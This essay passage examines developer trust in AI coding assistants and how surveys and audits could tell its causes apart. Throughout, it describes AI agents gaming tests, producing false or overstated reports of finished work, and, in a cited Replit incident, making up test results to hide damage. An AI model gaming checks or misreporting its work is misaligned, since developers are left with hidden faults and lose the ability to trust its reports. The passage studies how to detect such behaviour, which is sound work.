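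Pressure of this kind could lead people to use AI for tasks it doesn't suit, as well as turning sceptics into users. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Repeated or off-task queries made up 31% of the total. When the company lowered the target to 100, the number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about nine tenths of the drop. The employees were not specifically software developers, but the result shows how a mandate can inflate use without a matching growth in confidence.

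DORA asked developers directly about their other worries. Storer (2025), in *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*, reports on interviews of about 90 minutes with eight development professionals. The interviews produced eleven categories of concern, five of which at least half of the participants shared:

| Concern | Participants, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Their data leaking through use in training AI models | 5 |
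| Losing their own skills | 5 |
| AI displacing development jobs | 4 |
| Malicious use of AI | 4 |
| Effects on the culture of software development, such as who gets credit | 4 |

Some participants worried about privacy even though their employer's contract ruled out training on their data. One didn't believe the terms of service. Such a person might call an assistant untrustworthy but still think its code is excellent. Baltes and colleagues describe how trust in a company can transfer to its tools, and distrust could presumably transfer too.

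The effect of job worries on trust is less clear. The four participants who mentioned job displacement didn't think their own jobs were at risk, and one of them expected AI to create jobs. But Storer also cites an earlier DORA finding that awareness of possible job losses hinders trust in AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which frequent users of AI programming tools trusted them more and also felt a greater threat to their job security. Both results could hold if fear lowers trust among people with the same amount of experience, while greater experience raises both fear and trust. A survey of trust can't separate these effects unless it also measures experience and fear of job loss.

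Eight interviews can't show how common these concerns are. Storer asked specifically for worries other than accuracy, so the essay also can't show how they compare with worries about accuracy. Stack Overflow's 2025 question was about accuracy, but respondents may read it more broadly and let these other concerns affect their answers. Even Stack Overflow's chief executive, in his interview with McKinsey, counts privacy, control and job security as part of trust.

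### Failures that nobody notices

All these explanations assume that developers know how often their tools fail, but test gaming produces failures that look like successes.

Suppose developers give 100 tasks to each of two models. Model A makes 20 ordinary errors. Model B makes only 10, but also games the tests in 16 other tasks. Developers notice 80% of the ordinary errors and half of the gamed tasks:

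| Per 100 tasks | Model A | Model B | Model B, gaming harder to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary errors noticed | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Gamed tasks | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Gamed tasks noticed | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| All failures | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| All failures noticed | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Failures still hidden | 4 | 10 | 16 |

Users of each model notice 16 failures, so they might report the same trust, even though B leaves 10 faults in its users' code and A leaves 4. In the last column, developers notice only 2 of the 16 gamed tasks, so B's users see 10 failures. They might well trust B more than A's users trust A, although B fails more often.

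With these numbers, B looks better than A whenever developers notice fewer than half of the gamed tasks. But B is actually worse only if it games more than 10 tasks in 100, which is a lot. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), 14 agent set-ups were run 12 times each, and most never both took a planted shortcut and reported the job as done. If B gamed two tasks, it would fail on 12 and A on 20, so its users would be right to prefer it. Rare test gaming can still make a model look better than it is, but it won't reverse a difference this large.

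A lower detection rate for gamed tasks is plausible. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They gave ten students up to ten minutes to judge each program and let them write and run their own tests. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote after, although they spent slightly longer on the later programs. Some of the later programs passed every test the students wrote, and the later code was harder to read.

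These results imply detection rates of about 70% before training and 52% after it. If the first rate applied to ordinary errors and the second to gamed tasks, A's users would notice about 14 failures and miss 6, while B's would notice about 15 and miss nearly 11. B would look only slightly worse, although it fails 30% more often. This estimate is rough because not every wrong program after training was a case of test gaming. Developers may also notice more than students do when they know the project well, or less when they are in a hurry.

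Ordinary errors can be hard to notice too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 agent runs, many of them security problems in code that passed its tests. So even an audit that found many hidden faults wouldn't prove that agents had gamed their tests.

An agent's account of its work can also hide a fault. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of disputed claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done", leaving the developer's request unfulfilled. This was probably an ordinary error, since the work was real and the tests passed,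 but a developer who relied on the report would have missed it.

The detection rate may also depend on whether someone else can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed simulated customer service tasks. Agents claimed success in almost half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Other differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap. But if coding agents behave similarly, two developers using the same model could notice very different shares of its failures.

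### Do hidden failures come out eventually?

Hidden faults eventually cause trouble, and developers can hear about test gaming from other people. Either could still lower trust in model B in the example, even if its own users noticed little at first.

Suppose users find half of the hidden faults within a year. When gaming is hard to notice, B's users find 8 more faults and A's users find 2 more, which brings both totals to 18. The delay has corrected only part of the error, because the two models now look equally reliable although B still fails more often.

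The person who finds a fault may also be unable to connect it with the model. Baltes and colleagues point out that the developer who accepted the code may even have left the company by then. In some systems, nobody may notice the fault at all. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of a personal assistant that was in daily use and had 4,286 unit tests, describes errors that a language model turned into fluent, plausible text for the user.

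If trust fell because developers discovered faults late, it should fall some months after they started using a model. The fall should be larger among developers who maintain older code or repair live systems than among those who only write new features. Trust might even fall while the newest models were improving, because developers would be discovering the faults of last year's models.

Public reports of test gaming would produce a different pattern. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes an incident at Replit, a coding platform, in which an AI agent made up test results and data that concealed the damage it had done. The story became public in July 2025, after Stack Overflow's survey closed, so it can't explain that year's fall in trust. But developers do respond to such stories. One person Cheng and colleagues interviewed decided to check code more carefully after reading about a security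 breach that others blamed on Copilot.

If public reports lowered trust, it should fall soon after the news, among users and non-users alike, including people who use other companies' tools, and few of those who lost trust would report an incident of their own. If trust fell because developers noticed models gaming tests, the fall should be concentrated among users of particular models who can describe what happened. The yearly surveys can't separate these patterns because they don't follow the same people or ask what happened to them.

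### A survey that could separate the causes

A better survey would need several parts, since no single question can separate all the causes:

| Part of the survey | What it would identify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same base every year, with users, former users and non-users reported separately | Whether a change comes from who answered | Some people will rate tools they hardly know |
| The same people every year | Whether individuals changed their minds or newcomers brought the average down | Payment, reminders and people who drop out |
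| Trust in a named tool for a named task | The effect of harder work or a different model | A longer form or smaller groups |
| Separate questions about expectations, job security, privacy and pressure from employers | Reasons for distrust other than the output | More questions, and people may misjudge their own reasons |
| Questions about specific events | Noticed test gaming and false reports of success | People forget events and miss others |
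| Answers linked to audited records of the work | Failures that developers missed | Expert time, privacy risks and an unusual group of volunteers |

The easiest improvement is to keep the same rules each year for which respondents form the base, and to publish each group's answers. Stack Overflow could also ask some respondents the 2025 trust question and the rest the 2026 one to measure the effect of the wording.

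Following the same developers from year to year costs much more. A survey that started with 5,000 developers and lost 30% of its participants each year would have 2,450 left after two years. Developers who lost interest in AI might leave first, so the organisers would have to compare the early answers of those who left and those who stayed. Each year, they would also need to recruit developers who had just started using AI.

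Asking about every tool and task would make the form too long. The survey could instead ask each person about one task, chosen at random from those she had done that week. But even if 5,000 respondents were divided equally among three tools and four kinds of task, each group would have only about 417 people. Each group's trust figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is too large to detect a small change.

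Questions about events need careful wording. "Did the agent edit your tests?" would mostly count normal work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. A narrower check found no case where an agent had marked a test to be skipped, or where the agent's version passed its tests while the original tests failed. A better question would be "In the last month, did an AI tool remove or weaken an existing test without your permission?" Another could ask whether a tool had reported finishing work that it hadn't finished. Both would still miss anything the respondent hadn't noticed.

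### What the records would add

Only an independent check of the work can measure the detection rate. Auditors who examined the tasks in the earlier example would find 20 failures for A, of which users had noticed 80%. For B, they would find 26, of which users had noticed 62% or, in the harder case, 38%. With those results, the survey could measure calibration as well as trust.

SWE-chat shows that collecting such records is possible. Developers install a tool that saves their sessions, links them to the code they commit, and records who wrote each line. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. But all the projects are public, the participants are early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from one product, Claude Code. Companies with confidential code would be much less willing to take part. People may also work more carefully when they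 know someone will read their sessions.

Finding a fault doesn't reveal its cause. Auditors can run extra tests the agent never saw, as *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, does. Code that passes the visible tests and fails the extra ones is suspicious, but both functions in the median example would do that, so someone still has to read the code. In *EvilGenie*, people reviewed every solution an automatic check had flagged and assumed the rest weren't reward hacking, so its rates of reward hacking are minimums.

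Automation can reduce the work of checking agents' reports. *Low-Cost Assays* describes a simple check for agents that claim to have passed tests without running any. Yang and colleagues used the model GPT-6 Astra to build a more thorough detector, which found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. That is good enough to choose sessions for human review, but the detector only checks whether a report matches the records, not whether the agent gamed a test.

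The best compromise would probably be to give everyone a short survey and audit the task records of a small group of respondents. If auditing a task took half an hour, 1,000 tasks would take 500 hours. If agents gamed tests in 1% of those tasks, the auditors would find only about ten cases, too few to show whether test gaming lowers trust. They would need to audit far more tasks, or concentrate on suspicious ones and audit a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases they had missed.
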